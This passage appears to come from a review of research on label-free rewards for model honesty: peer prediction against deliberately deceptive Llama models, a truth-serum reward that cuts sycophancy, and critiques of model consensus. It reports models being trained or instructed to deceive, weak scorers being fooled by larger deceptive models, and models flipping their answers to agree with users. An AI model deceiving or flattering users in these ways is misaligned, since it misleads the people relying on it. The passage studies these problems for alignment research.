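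To test this as a training reward, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from 85 subject areas. SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters to Llama's 8 billion, scored the answers. The researchers made a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs with DPO. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, more than it did when a model with 7 billion parameters judged which answers were good.

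The training restored Llama's honesty rather than adding knowledge. Llama could already answer the questions before the researchers taught it to deceive, and the same training had little effect on a version they had not taught to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well scores separate honest from deceptive answers. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger. The researchers compare the scorer to a juror. A weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps a great deal and a lying one does obvious damage, while a capable juror can work out most of the case alone.

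The pattern is also worrying. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the correctness of answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scorer or judge (billions of parameters) | 0.135 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model acting as judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest scorer, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no result are always low, which explains why the numbers are small but not why two of them are negative. They also note that averaging by subject gives a stronger figure of 0.50. Results varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Developers would clearly have to follow the researchers' advice to try several scorers on questions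 with known answers before choosing one.

The proof that models score best by answering honestly assumes that they all share a prior, as most peer prediction methods do. Models trained on different data may not. The proposed fix is to draw many answering models and many scorers from a varied population and average over them, so that a model gains little by tailoring a lie to one scorer's beliefs. Suppose one model's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than a factor of 2.7, and two models never disagree about a probability by more than that factor. With four possible answers, the formula then gives about 1,500 answering models and 1,500 scorers as the number needed to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 points with 95% probability. The training experiment used four answering models and one scorer, so this theorem doesn't explain its success.

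Whether honest answers score higher also depends on how many of the answering models are honest. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored higher when two or more of the four answering models were deceptive. With a much smaller scorer, honest answers mostly still scored higher, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

### A truth serum for one model

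*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a method that uses the Bayesian truth serum as a reward and needs only one model. Each prompt contains a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. The model writes 64 responses to each prompt, each with an answer and a guess at the percentage of people who would say "true". The researchers treat each response as a rater, score it with Prelec's formula, and train the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

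Suppose the user wrongly says "true" and 16 of the 64 responses (25%) agree. If the average prediction across the responses was that 40% would agree, agreement is less common than predicted and gets an information score of ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.47, while the honest answer gets ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22. If the average prediction were only 10%, agreement would get 0.92 and the honest answer −0.18. The method therefore depends on roughly accurate predictions, which the second half of Prelec's formula rewards. In four of the five training runs that used some part of the formula, sycophancy rose before it fell, as expected if the model has to learn to predict first.

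The main test used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 100 questions it hadn't trained on. Nobody told the model which answers were correct. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by two points.

The researchers then changed the reward to see which part mattered. In the table, "flips" are answers that change when the user gives an opinion.

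| Reward | Change in flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 points | +13 points |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Known correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum for small groups | +11 | −13 |
| The same, with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

The information score fails on its own because nothing keeps the predictions accurate. If every response says "true" while predicting that only 10% of responses will, each earns ln(1/0.10) = 2.30, whatever the question. In that run, the model did end up giving the same answer to every question.

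Two of the three alternative payment rules have the stronger guarantee for small groups, but neither reduced sycophancy. The peer truth serum, which uses no predictions, did reduce it. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that paying more for rarer answers is what matters. If most of a group has drifted towards the user's view, this gives the honest minority an advantage, whereas paying for matching another response doesn't penalise the drift.

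They offer this as a conjecture, and their own results give reasons to doubt it. The robust rules compare each response with two others instead of all 64, so luck affects their scores much more, which could explain the failures. The prediction score doesn't reward rarity or depend on the answer, yet using it alone produced most of the benefit. The researchers can't explain this, but one of their guesses is that simply being told in the prompt that answers more common than expected are rewarded discourages the model from going along with the user.

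The other four models benefited less. None changed significantly on single questions asked in the ordinary way. All five models held their positions longer when a user pushed back over several turns, but the overall improvement wasn't significant for two of them. Each result comes from one training run. A developer who has correct answers should use them, because fine-tuning on examples where the user's opinion doesn't affect the correct answer cut flips by 23 points with about one-eightieth of the computing.

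This experiment didn't include hard tasks, where a reward that needs no labels is most valuable. The questions covered topics like world capitals and common myths, and the untrained model got 80% of them right even under pressure. To improve, it mostly needed to stop abandoning answers it already had.

### Consensus among models that are wrong

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of comparing models' answers can replace checking them. The researchers asked five openly available models 335 yes-or-no questions about common sense, facts, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving up to 125 votes per question. The researchers combined the votes in five ways, including a simple majority and weighting by stated confidence, but none reliably beat a single answer from a single model.

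One of the five, the surprisingly popular rule, picks answers the way the truth serum rewards them. Suppose 80% of people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and people predict on average that 92% will say so. The correct answer, "no", gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule picks it. The rule works because the minority who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people don't.

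The models rarely had such a minority. On the expert questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, but on other sets it did no better than chance. A developer who can't check answers wouldn't know which case applied. The models were also much better at predicting how other models would vote than at answering correctly. Any reward based on such predictions could therefore give a high score to a model that answers the questions poorly.

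The researchers trace the failure to shared errors. On a set of maths problems, when several models got the same problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Shared misconceptions explain only part of this agreement. The researchers also showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Although there was no right answer, the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35.

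Parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. The expert set has only 35 questions, all from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had removed questions that leading models could answer, so models were bound to do badly on the rest. On future events, each model scored about 50% alone, so their answers may have contained no useful information for voting to combine. By contrast, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions.

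Agreement between different models can also help with reasoning. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and used other models' agreement to choose among them. On all seven sets of problems, this was more accurate than taking the first model's most common answer, by between 0.5 and 20 points. The paper attributes this to the models making different mistakes, which is possible in competition maths because each problem has countless wrong answers. When raters choose between response A and response B, all those who are wrong give the same answer, so agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

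Letting models discuss the question may not help either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of small models can come to agree confidently on false claims through discussion, and that which models talk to each other makes little difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps people but not weaker models.

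Mytsyk and colleagues reply that shared misconceptions are a reason to reward surprise instead of agreement. This answers the objection only in part, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested a surprise signal and found that it could favor wrong answers. Mytsyk and colleagues also concede that their results "say nothing about correctness" and that training a mistaken model this way would preserve its mistake. On this reading, the two papers are compatible, because a truth serum can bring a model's answers closer to its beliefs, but comparing answers cannot show that those beliefs are true.

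Qiu and colleagues had a related worry, that their method might simply reward answers for resembling those of an honest majority. They repeated their tests with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and found similar patterns. This is good evidence that the method can detect deception, but it doesn't cover the case in which every model is honest but makes the same mistake.

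### Whether copies count as separate raters

Mytsyk and colleagues' proofs treat the 64 responses as independent draws from one underlying belief. This is reasonable for finding out what the model believes. If 60 of the 64 responses are "false" when nobody is pressing the model, "false" is very probably its view. But all 64 responses come from the same training, so they count as little more than one opinion on whether the statement is actually false.

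A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra raters. If the errors of any two raters have the correlation ρ, then averaging n raters is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 64 raters are about as informative as nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are about as informative as two, and a million raters would be no better. Making a model's answers more random doesn't lower the correlation much. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

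The same reward could make a mistaken model harder to correct. Suppose a model wrongly believes a tax return is due in March, and a user says it is due in January. If most of the 64 responses still give March and the predictions are accurate, the truth serum trains the model to resist a user who is right.

Different models are better raters than copies of one model, as long as they make different mistakes. A developer can test for this on questions with known answers by checking how often two models choose the same wrong option. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues expect real improvement only from adding something that voting lacks, such as search results, human feedback, models trained on separate data, or a checker trained on labelled evidence. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of their paper, suggests using agreement as a warning sign that a question needs such a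 check, not as proof of the answer.

Outcomes are one source of outside evidence that doesn't require anybody to understand the task. Perhaps no programmer or model can tell by reading a 10,000-line patch whether it is safe, but the version history will show within a month whether the project kept it. A developer can use such results to learn which raters' forecasts deserve weight. No similar outcome would show whether a new theory of consciousness is correct. For questions like that, the developer can only test raters on other questions that somebody can settle, and hope that their errors are no more correlated on the ones that nobody can.
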